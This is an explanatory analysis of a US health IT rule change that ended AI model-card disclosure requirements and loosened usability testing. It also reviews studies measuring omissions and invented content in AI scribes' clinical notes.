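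HTI-1's wording supports them. It required access for a limited set of users, so ONC evidently never expected every nurse to consult a card before acting on an alert. Similarly, a school's catering manager can use food labels to keep nuts out of the kitchen even if no child ever reads them. A bedside clinician's lack of time therefore doesn't matter if someone else at the hospital has time to read the card. ONC comes closer to answering the objection in its remark about administrators, but that remark depends on the same missing evidence.

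A model card might well have helped a committee spot the flaw described in a 2019 *Science* study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, on which the California Department of Justice relied heavily. The study examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs and treated them as a measure of medical need. Black patients tend to have less access to care and so cost less, and the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. A model card had to describe the tool's output, so a committee would have seen that a tool for finding sick patients predicted cost, and would have had an obvious reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of need. The fairness measures might have revealed the problem more directly, depending on which ones the developer chose.

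Other examples in California's letter are less convincing. In one, a team led by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, found racial bias in the psychiatric treatment advice of several leading AI platforms. Two models left out medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case description stated the patient's race, but suggested it when the description did not. These were large language models tested on written cases, and they would have had a model card only if a record company had supplied them as part of its certified software. The University of California San Francisco's experience is more relevant because it involved a model built into a record system. The model predicted missed appointments so that clinics could double-book the slots, and poorer and marginalised patients more often had to share theirs.

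A card is also reliable only if the developer is honest. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI company over allegations that it had misrepresented its products to providers. California cited the case in arguing that ONC should improve the cards rather than abolish them, and AMIA suggested collecting them in a central or public register where buyers could compare products. ONC chose to end the requirement instead. Public cards would have let independent researchers check developers' claims and made it much easier to find out whether people read the cards.

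### Cost, fairness to developers and other regulators

ONC also argued that the requirement held back the companies that had to write the cards. In the proposal, it said that removing the requirement would promote innovation by reducing burden. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, it said that the cost of compliance had discouraged investment. An example of a tool that a company shelved or delayed because of the 31 questions would strengthen this argument, but neither the reasons that California quotes nor Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final ones includes one.

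AMIA replied that developers had already done the work of complying, and that the remaining cost was mostly for keeping AI tools accurate and effective, which a responsible developer would do anyway. This is true of companies like Epic and Oracle Health, but less true of a new company seeking certification for the first time, which would face the whole cost at once. AMIA also underestimated the burden on existing developers, because they needed a new card for each new predictive tool.

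The California Department of Justice objected that ONC had counted the burden on developers but not on hospitals. A federal civil-rights rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. The model card covered most of those inputs. Without it, each hospital has to ask the vendor for this information separately.

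That objection also weakens ONC's claim that algorithm safety belongs to other regulators, namely the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the enforcers of the same civil-rights rule. That rule puts the duty on the hospital, and the card gave the hospital some of the facts it needed to comply. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, and AMIA complained that recent FDA guidance had narrowed that review further. Dividing the work would be reasonable if the other agencies collected the same information, but the FDA has no file for hospitals to consult on tools it never reviews.

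ONC had a stronger argument about unequal treatment. Certified developers had told it that it was "unacceptable" for other technology companies to sell similar AI without the same oversight. This was a reasonable complaint, because a start-up's competing sepsis alert needed no model card and posed the same risk to patients. California replied that certification is a mark of trust that influences the whole market, and accused ONC of regulating by the "lowest common denominator". But that does not make the rule fair to the companies it covered. It would have been better to extend the duty to other developers, as ONC tried to do in its 2023 proposal, although a certification programme can reach them only through the record systems their tools connect to. Ending the duty treats all developers equally, but it leaves hospitals with no guaranteed information about any of their AI tools.

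ONC also cited executive orders, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked. California replied, citing court decisions, that a president's instruction does not excuse an agency from giving adequate reasons for a change. Since ONC gave other reasons, this objection would matter mainly in a lawsuit, where a judge would have to decide whether a lack of published evidence after less than a year was reason enough.

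### What the final rule removed

A large majority of comments opposed removing the model card requirement, though Nonalgorithmic gives no count. The comments did not bind ONC, and people who object to a proposal are more likely to comment than people who are content with it. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but ended the requirement.

ONC's stated reasons for removing the requirement shifted slightly. In December 2025 it said it knew of no public evidence that anyone had used a model card. By October 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the reason was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. The later reason is more plausible, and opponents had largely conceded it, but it does not address their argument about purchasing and safety committees.

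Pennic lists the provisions that the final rule removed:

- Paragraphs (iv) and (v) of the decision-support criterion. HTI-1 had used paragraph (iv) to list the source attributes and paragraph (v) to require that selected users could read and edit them.
- Paragraph (vi), which contained the risk-management duty.
- Section 170.402(b)(4), which required developers to keep the source attributes and risk practices under review and up to date.

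Removing paragraph (v) could affect AI tools that health record companies do not supply. The paragraph required record systems to include fields where hospitals could document models they had built or bought elsewhere. A hospital that used those fields as its register of AI tools now depends on its vendor choosing to keep them.

It is less clear whether developers must still disclose the 13 facts about rule-based alerts. HTI-1 listed these in paragraph (iv) too, so removing the whole paragraph would also end the duty, in place since 2012, to show which guideline an alert is based on. However, Pennic describes only the predictive items as removed, and ONC said its proposal would "fully remove" the AI model cards but did not mention rule-based support. ONC may have kept the shorter list and renumbered it.

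Pennic's list does not include the first three paragraphs of the criterion. Under HTI-1, those paragraphs required record systems to show advice while clinicians were using the software, and to let selected staff choose which rule-based alerts to turn on and configure them for different roles. Systems also had to let clinicians give feedback on those alerts and let hospitals export the feedback for study. The same paragraphs required systems to let staff turn on predictive tools. AMIA described the proposal as also eliminating AI requirements on "intervention enablement", so that requirement may have been removed. Checks for drug interactions and allergies come under a separate criterion, which is not among the changes listed in ONC's table of contents for the final rule.

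From 28 December 2026, a certified record system must still be able to warn a doctor about a patient's allergy. But if it also uses a model to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, the company that supplied the model no longer has to tell the hospital which patients' data it was trained on or how often it is wrong.

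## Testing record software on doctors and nurses

Screen design also affects whether clinicians act correctly on a warning or pick the right drug. A separate ONC criterion, safety-enhanced design (45 CFR 170.315(g)(3)), required developers to test certain functions on users before certification. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing this criterion too. The final rule kept it, though probably in a weaker form.

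The criterion dates from 2012. In November 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, had called on HHS to specify how record vendors should manage quality and risk, with particular attention to usability. ONC responded by requiring user-centred design, which means designing software around its users and their tasks, then testing and revising it until they can do those tasks well. ONC let developers either follow a published standard or describe their own process and explain why the existing standards were impractical.

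ONC first applied the requirement to eight functions that it thought posed the greatest risk of harming patients. In 2015 it proposed to cover 17 and settled on 12. It has since dropped three of those from the programme as separate criteria (the lists of a patient's problems, drugs and drug allergies), which left nine at the time of HTI-5:

- ordering drugs, laboratory tests and imaging, which count as three functions
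- checking an order for drug interactions and allergies
- sending prescriptions electronically
- merging lists of drugs, allergies and problems that come from different sources
- decision support
- recording demographics
- listing implanted devices

A developer had to test only those of the nine functions that it submitted for certification. Epic and Oracle Health had to test all nine, while a company that certified only a tool for reporting cancer cases did not have to run any of these tests.

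### How a test runs

The developer runs the sessions itself or hires a usability firm. The testing laboratory checks that the developer's report contains what the criterion requires, but it doesn't watch doctors use the software.

Each function needs at least ten participants, but the criterion doesn't prohibit the same ten people from testing several functions in one sitting. A moderator gives each participant a written task, such as changing the dose of a drug, to complete in software that contains fictional patients. The moderator gives no help. An observer records whether the participant completed the task correctly and how long it took, and the participant then rates the task, usually from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). Usability specialists call this a summative test because it measures a finished design. Developers also run smaller, informal tests during design to find problems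 that they can fix cheaply.

The report follows a template from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each task, it gives the percentage of participants who succeeded and failed, the time they took, how widely the results varied, and the satisfaction ratings. It also describes the participants' jobs and experience, includes the scenarios, and lists areas for improvement. The report then goes on the public register of certified products, where any hospital or researcher can read it, whereas only selected hospital staff could see the model cards.

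The testing requirement had no pass mark, so a developer could report that four in ten participants had ordered the wrong drug and still get its software certified.

### The Tylenol order as a test task

Ratwani's example of a doctor who faces some 30 versions of Tylenol is a good case for such a test, because the doctor's intention is simple and only the list is complicated. Suppose that the written task is to order 650 milligrams of Tylenol by mouth, every six hours as needed, for an adult with a fever. The list includes tablets, liquids, suppositories, children's doses and products that combine Tylenol with another drug. Ten doctors try it, with these invented results:

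| Measure | Invented result | What the developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | 3 of 10 ordered the wrong version | The list leads doctors into errors |
| Average time | 50 seconds, against 15 for someone who knows the list | Doctors are reading through entries they don't need |
| Variation in time | From 15 seconds to two minutes | Some doctors know a shortcut that others can't find |
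| Satisfaction | 3 out of 5 | Doctors find the task mildly irritating |

The failure rate matters most for safety. Satisfaction ratings could miss the fault, because a doctor who quickly picks a suppository by mistake may not notice and may rate the task as easy. If all ten doctors found the right entry after a long search, the failure rate would be zero, but the developer could still see from their times that the list needed pruning.

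Ten people are enough to find a common fault and too few to find a rare one. If a design misleads a share *p* of doctors, the chance that at least one of ten participants makes the error is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For three common rates:

- *p* = 30%: 1 − 0.70¹⁰ = 97%
- *p* = 5%: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%
- *p* = 1%: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 10%

A test of this size would almost certainly catch the Tylenol list in the table. It would probably miss a screen that misleads one doctor in a hundred, though a hospital placing 100,000 drug orders a year on that screen could expect about 1,000 errors. This limitation is a reason to test with more people or watch for errors after release, not to skip the test.

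The test results also depend on which list the developer uses. Hospitals decide which drugs, doses and ready-made orders appear on their own screens. A developer could test a demonstration list with four kinds of Tylenol and report that everybody succeeded, even though a doctor may later face 30 versions because of choices the hospital made.

### Real World Testing is a different duty

The programme also requires Real World Testing, in which developers must show that their certified products exchange data properly after release, in the kinds of places where they sell them. This requirement comes from the Cures Act and is in a separate part of the regulations, 45 CFR 170.405. For example, a developer might count how many patient summaries its customers sent to other hospitals and how many arrived intact. The testing doesn't require watching doctors use the software, so a product could pass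 with all 30 versions of Tylenol on its list.

In May 2026, KFF Health News conflated Real World Testing with safety-enhanced design when it wrote that "real-world user testing" was meant to simplify record design for doctors, which was the purpose of safety-enhanced design. ONC proposed to remove safety-enhanced design but only to narrow Real World Testing. A reader who confuses the two could mistake the end of the annual Real World Testing plans for the end of testing on doctors and nurses.

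### Evidence that poor design harms patients

Most research on this question comes from Ratwani and his colleagues at MedStar Health. They have a stake in the subject, and Ratwani has been a prominent critic of the proposal, but they have published their methods and counts.

For *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (2018), Jessica Howe, Ratwani and colleagues searched 1.735 million safety reports that hospital staff had filed from 2013 to 2016, most of them from Pennsylvania. They kept the 1,956 that named a record vendor or product and that staff had marked as possible harm. In 557 of these, the wording suggested that poor usability had contributed to the possible harm. Of the 557 patients, 468 needed monitoring to confirm that they had not been harmed. Another 80 may have suffered temporary harm, seven may have suffered permanent harm, and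 two may have needed life-saving treatment or died.

The 557 reports are only 0.03% of the total, but that figure is an unreliable measure of how often poor design causes harm. A nurse who reports that a patient received the wrong dose has no particular reason to name the software company, and staff leave many errors unreported. The true number is therefore almost certainly higher. But a report records what one member of staff thought had happened, and the researchers could not check whether a better screen would have prevented it.

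Ratwani and colleagues got a very different proportion in *Identifying Electronic Health Record Usability and Safety Challenges in Pediatric Settings* (2018), which started from reports that probably involved the software. They read 9,000 reports about medication from three institutions that treat children. They judged that usability problems had contributed to 3,243 (36%), and that 609 of those might have harmed the child. The most common medication error was a wrong dose. Children's doses usually depend on weight, so a screen that makes a dose hard to read or check is especially dangerous.

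A third project came close to testing the Tylenol example directly. In *A Usability and Safety Analysis of Electronic Health Records* (2018), Ratwani and colleagues asked 12 to 15 emergency doctors at each of four hospitals to place the same orders for fictional patients. Two hospitals used Epic and two used Cerner, which is now Oracle Health. The share of doctors who made an error when ordering Tylenol ranged from none at one hospital to 30% at another. For a harder order, a course of the steroid prednisone with a dose that falls day by day, the share ranged from 17% to 50%. On some tasks, doctors at one hospital took about nine times as long as doctors at another.

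The exact percentages are unreliable because each hospital had so few doctors that one more error would change its result by seven or eight points. The researchers also measured errors in a simulation, without the pharmacists who might catch a bad order before it reached a patient. But the differences were large, both between vendors and between hospitals that used the same vendor's product, even though all the systems were federally certified.

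The results support the idea behind the criterion, because a short test with about a dozen doctors exposed serious faults in systems that hospitals were already using. They also suggest that a test by the developer before release isn't enough, because part of the problem arises when each hospital sets up the software. A hospital would learn more by repeating the test on its own screens than by reading the developer's report, but ONC certifies products and has never required hospitals to run such tests.

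### How well developers followed the rule

Ratwani and colleagues also used the public test reports to check the vendors. In *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (2015), they looked for reports from 50 widely used vendors and found 41. Fourteen of the 41 vendors did not state which user-centred design process they used, although the rule required it. Twenty-six tested their software on fewer than 15 people, the number that usability guidance recommended at the time. Only nine tested it on at least 15 people with a clinical background. Seven tested it on no doctors, and two used their own employees.

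The certification bodies had approved all of these products. Enforcement was therefore part of the problem, since a reviewer needs no expertise to notice that a required statement is missing. ONC tightened the criterion the following month by spelling out what developers had to report and setting a minimum number of participants. But it set that minimum at ten rather than 15, and it required developers to describe the participants without requiring them all to be clinicians.

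It isn't clear that the tighter version made records easier to use. In *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (2019), Kylie Gomes and Ratwani compared the satisfaction scores that developers reported under the 2014 and 2015 versions of the criteria and found no significant improvement. Doctors who use the systems every day are much less happy with them than one would expect after a decade of mandatory user testing. In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout Among US Physicians* (2020), Edward Melnick and colleagues reported that 870 American physicians gave their record systems a mean score of 45.9 on a standard scale from 0 to 100, on which the average product scores 68.

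None of these studies compares patient harm with and without the criterion. Such a comparison would be difficult because nearly every hospital adopted certified software in the same few years. There is good evidence that badly designed screens contribute to medical errors, but the evidence on whether this requirement reduced those errors is thin, and some of it is discouraging.

### The case for removing it, and the objections

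ONC relied on that weakness when it proposed removing the criterion. It wrote that the criterion's "impact has diminished" since 2012. Developers had to recruit ten participants, run the tests and submit measurements for each function, and ONC said this paperwork had sometimes delayed a product's certification without improving its design. It expected developers to use the time saved for more innovative ways of making their products safe. It also said it had seen little use of the published reports.

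Some of this is persuasive. A test can easily become a formality when it has no pass mark and the developer designs it and runs it on a list of its own choosing. A company that takes usability seriously will test with users anyway, and earlier, when it can still change the design, so the summative test mostly adds a report to write.

The argument is weaker for a company that doesn't take usability seriously. The 2015 review suggests there were quite a few such companies, and a developer that tested its product on its own staff when the rule was in force seems unlikely to recruit more doctors once the rule is gone. ONC did not explain why developers would spend the money saved on design. It could also have answered the complaint about formality by fixing the test, such as by requiring clinicians as participants or a standard set of tasks, so that hospitals could compare products.

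These reports did have readers, so the point about unused reports is less convincing here than it was for the model cards. Ratwani's group used them to discover that a third of developers had broken the rule. A hospital benefits from that kind of work even if none of its staff has ever opened a report.

Ratwani objected to the proposal because of its consequences for patients. He told KFF Health News that a cluttered record might make the medication list "so complicated and confusing that the ordering provider selects the wrong medication". The same article reported concern among hospitals and developers about ending user tests, even though developers would have saved money.

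Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health took references to enforcement discretion to mean that developers would still have to run the tests but could stop reporting the results. That does not match the proposal for safety-enhanced design, under which ONC would remove the whole criterion, including testing, on the day the final rule took effect. Burchell may have been describing a period before repeal in which ONC had stopped asking for reports, or she may have meant a different requirement. In April 2025, for example, ONC used enforcement discretion to cut back the statistics that developers must submit on how customers use their products. If she was right about the practical effect, the proposal would have saved developers little work and left everyone else without the results.

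### What the final rule kept

ONC did not carry out the removal. Pennic wrote that regulators "held the line on usability and quality management baselines". The quality management criterion requires developers to identify the system they use to control quality. ONC had proposed removing it too, arguing that such systems were now common. It cited the 26,833 certificates that American organisations held for a general quality standard, but that figure covers every industry, so it is weak evidence about medical software.

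The criterion may have changed, however. Gayed reports that safety-enhanced design "stays, but moves from summative laboratory testing to attestation". An attestation is a signed statement by the developer that it has done what the rule requires. Gayed cites Pennic's article, so this is a second-hand account of a technical provision. It does fit the count of seven revisions, because another criterion must have taken the place of patient demographics, and safety-enhanced design is a plausible candidate.

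If Gayed is right, the effect depends largely on what developers have to attest to. A developer might have to declare that it tested each function on ten people and keep the results, which is close to the outcome Burchell described. Or it might have to declare only that it followed a user-centred design process, in which case it could certify an ordering screen that no doctor outside the company had tried. "Laboratory testing" loosely describes the old rule, under which developers ran the sessions and laboratories checked the paperwork, so the change most likely means that developers no longer have to submit the test report.

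Either version would leave outsiders with less information. Under the old rule, a developer that tested its product on ten people, none of them doctors, had to disclose that publicly. Under an attestation, the same developer would sign a form, and hospitals and researchers would have no measurements to examine. ONC and the certification bodies could still investigate a false statement, but they would need a reason to suspect it. For years they approved reports that were plainly missing required information.

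The May 2026 article is therefore out of date on this point. KFF Health News correctly reported that ONC had proposed to drop the user-testing requirement, but ONC later decided to keep the criterion. The administration has not abolished it, but has loosened it, unless Gayed's account of the attestation is mistaken.

### What user testing can do for AI features

When ONC replaced its decision-support criterion in HTI-1, it added the new one to the list of criteria that require user testing. A developer that certified a record system with a sepsis predictor therefore had to test the decision-support function with at least ten people.

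The test covered how staff used the screen, not the accuracy of the model behind it. In a typical session, a nurse might have to find out why a warning had appeared, or a staff member might have to turn on a predictive tool. All ten participants could succeed even if the model missed two thirds of real sepsis cases, because the patients in a usability test are fictional and the developer decides in advance when the warning appears. Information about accuracy belonged in the model card, which ONC no longer requires. If user testing continues in full, hospitals may learn that nurses can easily read a warning but not how often the warning is wrong.

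User tests could still reveal whether people accept bad advice from software, a danger that accuracy figures don't show. Suppose a record system uses AI to suggest the Tylenol order, so the doctor sees one proposed entry instead of 30. Doctors would probably finish faster and rate the task as easier. To find out whether the feature was safe, the developer would have to plant a wrong suggestion, such as an adult dose for a small child, and count how many of the ten doctors signed it. The criterion didn't require such a test, so a developer could test only correct suggestions and report perfect results.

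Many AI features also fall outside the nine functions, including summarising a long chart, drafting a reply to a patient's message and writing a clinical note. Even a record company that built an AI scribe into its certified product therefore did not have to test whether doctors notice errors in the scribe's drafts.

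## How AI note-taking software works and where its notes go wrong

An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes the speech, labels each speaker, and passes the transcript to a large language model that drafts the clinical note. The draft goes into the patient's record for the clinician to correct and sign. Errors can enter at every step, and some are much easier to notice than others.

Most of the public evidence comes from bench tests, in which researchers run simulated visits through commercial scribes and compare the notes with what people said. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on 14 visits. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three on 142 consultations. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues,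 2026) had 16 specialists see actors playing patients and then rate the notes that two scribes had written. Those visits took place at the simulation centre of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. All three papers withhold the products' names.

### From the conversation to the draft

The clinician starts the recording, often on a phone, and should tell the patient first. Kaiser Permanente told Proof News that both patients and staff can decline to use its scribe (*Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*). But GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) warns that patients elsewhere may not always know about the recording. KFF Health News reported that vendors may also use data from a visit to improve their software without telling the patient, and they have more freedom to do so once they remove identifying details.

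Errors at this step usually occur because the microphone never picks up something important. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes can document only what someone says aloud. If a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen, finds it tender and says nothing, the scribe can't record the finding, and only the doctor can notice the omission. Doctors can narrate their findings, but a gastroenterologist in Brunner's study reported becoming "more robotic" with patients when doing so.

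Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text, and it often gets drug names wrong. In Fox's test, it transcribed Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. Four of Anderson's five scribes produced transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note; the two best products made about six each and the worst made 22. Only about a fifth of these errors reached the note, so the language model may correct some of them. The prescriber, the patient or a pharmacist could spot a wrong drug if they read the note.

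The software also has to work out who is speaking, and about whom. One scribe in Fox's test attributed a maternal grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, which could distort an estimate of inherited risk. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the scribe recorded that the clinician had explained them during the visit. Patients are probably the most likely to catch mistakes about their relatives, and some get the chance. *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist* (Andrews, 2026) described a Pennsylvania doctor who showed a patient the AI summary at the end of her check-up.

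Next, the language model selects what belongs in the note, rewords it and sorts it under headings such as history, examination and plan. It can omit facts, as when two of Anderson's scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. It can also invent them. During a telephone consultation in Fox's test, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the scribe's note contained an examination section describing the patient's rash.

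AI scribes also make subtler errors by changing how certain or how complete something is. One clinician in Fox's test proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the thumb splint had been put on. Neurologists in Brunner's study complained that the scribes named one definite disease when the neurologists were weighing several. A clinician who reads the draft closely could catch any of these errors, but an omission is harder to catch than an invention because nothing on the page looks wrong, and the clinician has to remember what is missing.

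Finally, the draft enters the patient's record, where it may conflict with earlier entries. Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient records, and the scribes often filled in names and sexes that nobody had mentioned. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe entered the name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the record would have the name, but it might still make errors when the record and the conversation differ, for example when a patient has stopped taking a drug that remains on the medication list. Fox and colleagues did not test that. Someone would have to compare the draft with the older record to find such a conflict.

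### Why a transcript can miss mania

Perfect speech recognition would not fix the problem Paul Boyer describes with his AI scribe at Kaiser Permanente. He told KFF Health News that the software, made by Abridge, is "not good at picking up on clinical nuance" or emotional tone. With manic patients, he said, what they say matters less than how they say it.

Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people often talk very fast, resist interruption and jump from one subject to another. Suppose a patient tells a therapist, barely pausing for breath, that she slept three hours, feels wonderful and has started two businesses. A transcript would keep her words but not their speed. A language model might then turn them into a tidy sentence about good mood and new business ventures, removing the disorder in her speech, which was one of the signs the therapist needed to record.

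The therapist is almost the only person who could correct this, because another clinician reading the note would see a cheerful, organised patient, and the patient herself might agree with every word. Boyer described one product from his own experience and didn't measure how often it failed, but his explanation makes sense for any scribe that works mainly from a transcript.

Scribes can also miss what patients say about their mental health. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised how the province had evaluated the 20 scribe vendors it approved for doctors to buy from. In the province's own tests, 17 of the 20 products missed key details about mental-health issues raised in conversation, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Nine invented information, including referrals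 for therapy that nobody had made, and 12 recorded something incorrectly. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that these errors arose during testing and not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The errors did arise in testing, but the province approved the products despite them.

### The Veterans Health Administration comparison

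The largest comparison of AI scribes with people also comes from the VHA. Ashok Reddy, Karin Nelson and colleagues published it in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 as *Rapid Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Technology Used for Ambient Dictation in Primary Care*. They recorded five simulated visits: acute low back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's follow-up of a patient with heart failure. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which ones AI had written, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

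The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). They scored each note out of five on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and freedom from invented content, for a maximum of 50.

The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. For back pain they averaged 43.8, against 20.3 for the scribes' notes. The other gaps epocrates reported, for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8), were much smaller. Across all the cases, the scribes trailed most on thoroughness (1.23 points out of five), followed by organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03), according to HealthDay (2026). Reddy and colleagues were particularly concerned about omissions, because a missing fact can affect the patient's follow-up care.

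The researchers also made some recordings difficult on purpose. Two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another, according to the NEJM Clinician summary, both patient and clinician wore masks. The gaps were wider with noise and masks. Real clinics have both, so these were fair tests, but the scores don't measure how scribes perform in a quiet room.

The study has several other limits:

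- Reddy and colleagues could not report results by vendor because of their contracts. A hospital therefore can't tell whether the scribe it uses was the best or the worst of the 11.
- The clinicians were working from recordings, with no patients waiting. A doctor writing the twentieth note of the day might do worse.
- The raters scored the scribes' notes as unedited drafts, whereas a clinician is supposed to correct a draft before signing it.
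- PDQI-9 can depend heavily on who is rating. When two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes in a 2017 study that Fox and colleagues cite, the correlation between their scores was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

The last limit makes the exact scores doubtful, but it can't easily explain why the clinicians scored higher in every case and on all ten qualities. The second limit may matter more. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient appointments, one written by the clinician in the usual way and one by a scribe. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organised, though slightly less accurate. Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that scribes compare better with the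 notes clinicians write at work than with those clinicians write for a study.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that, in a study of 710 emergency visits, notes written by Abridge's software were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

Physicians also write things that didn't happen. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study by the AI scribe company Suki, used 97 recorded visits to compare Suki's notes with physicians' notes. Reviewers reported invented content in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The direction of the result is more believable because Suki found its own product worse. But reviewers answered only one yes-or-no question about invented content, and some may have counted a reasonable inference as an invention.

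### Counting omissions and inventions

A hospital can't tell from a quality score how often a note contains a dangerous error. Several teams have counted errors instead, including two that tested scribes before Fox's team did. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) ran two popular products through simulated visits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Sandra Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to check drafts from their own clinics. Ratwani, the main critic in the May 2026 article, co-authored both Biro's and Anderson's studies.

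| Study | Products and versions | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | One scribe, used in July and August 2024 | 356 drafts from real visits | 18% of notes had an accidental omission |
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes, versions not given | 127 errors in notes from simulated visits | Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's |
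| Anderson and colleagues | Four commercial scribes and one free one, in the versions current from December 2024 to February 2025 | Key facts from 14 simulated visits | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong; 76.3% of errors were omissions |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, used in June and August 2026, with no version numbers available | 565 notes from 142 simulated consultations | 31.3% of notes had at least one verified error; 23.1% of verified findings were omissions |

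Anderson's average includes the free product, which omitted or got wrong 46.1% of the key facts. The four commercial scribes averaged about 21%. Two clinicians judged that roughly three errors per visit could cause moderate or severe harm if nobody corrected them. They rated one error as potentially fatal. In a visit for pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor ordered immediate admission and a named antibiotic at a stated dose, but the free scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

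The scribes also got different facts wrong. Only 36% of the key facts were captured correctly by all five, and 4% were missed or garbled by all five. A hospital therefore can't learn much about its own scribe from a test of another company's.

Fox and colleagues used AI models to count the errors. One model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, then filtered out the less important ones. Two models from different companies tried to reject each of the remaining 5,898, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings, from 177 of the 565 notes. Many were repeats of the same mistake, so Fox's team estimates there were about 265 distinct errors. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

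The largest group of errors concerned allergies and drugs. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500-milligram tablets of paracetamol, the drug in Tylenol, four times a day. The scribe recorded 500 milligrams up to four times a day, which is half the maximum dose. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so the invented allergy could have kept the patient from getting a useful treatment.

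The one-in-three figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues re-examined 115 of the notes with one of the same models but told it to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before signing. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall figure from 31.3% to 24.8%, and a link to the patient's record might prevent many of those errors. Fox's team works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so it has an interest in showing that measurement matters, but it also published its method and findings for others to check.

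For the same reason, the table doesn't show that omissions became rarer between 2024 and 2026. Fox's strict reviewers rejected 94% of the possible omissions found in a dedicated search, often because they judged the missing fact unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note. The most comparable figures in the table are the shares of notes with an omission, which were 18% in Taylor's study and 15.4% in Fox's, although the two teams used very different methods.

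The four studies in the table show that unedited AI drafts often contain mistakes, some of them serious. None of the studies counted errors in notes that clinicians had written for the same visits, so they can't show whether patients were safer before their doctors used an AI scribe.

### What the signature is worth

Clinicians are supposed to catch these errors when they review the notes. Reddy and colleagues described AI scribes as tools that produce drafts clinicians must edit, and a clinician who signs a note takes responsibility for it. Safety therefore depends on how many errors clinicians catch, which researchers have barely measured.

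Taylor Anderson told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on the edited note that enters the record. Fox and colleagues did not test which errors clinicians would have caught before signing. The available evidence is indirect and mostly discouraging.

Some of the evidence on errors comes from an older technology, speech-recognition dictation. Anderson and colleagues reviewed earlier research on it and reported that between 4.8% and 71% of signed notes contained errors. That wide range mostly reflects differences in how researchers count errors. In another study they cite, clinically significant errors remained in dictated documents after both a professional transcriptionist and a physician had checked them. Doctors who dictate choose their own words, so they may know better what the text should contain than doctors reading a scribe's draft.

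Anderson's team also cites a simulation in which clinicians editing AI-written replies to patients' messages often missed clinically relevant errors. Reviewing a scribe's note is a similar task. Errors should be harder to find in a note because it is much longer, though having just seen the patient should help the clinician notice them.

A scribe vendor's 2026 preprint, described by Fox and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of human and automated review. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed the problem in about three quarters of the faulty notes. It probably wasn't, since ten clinicians in a related study often disagreed about whether flagged errors were genuine. Even so, the clinicians in the preprint were looking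 for errors, and a doctor signing notes between patients is unlikely to do better.

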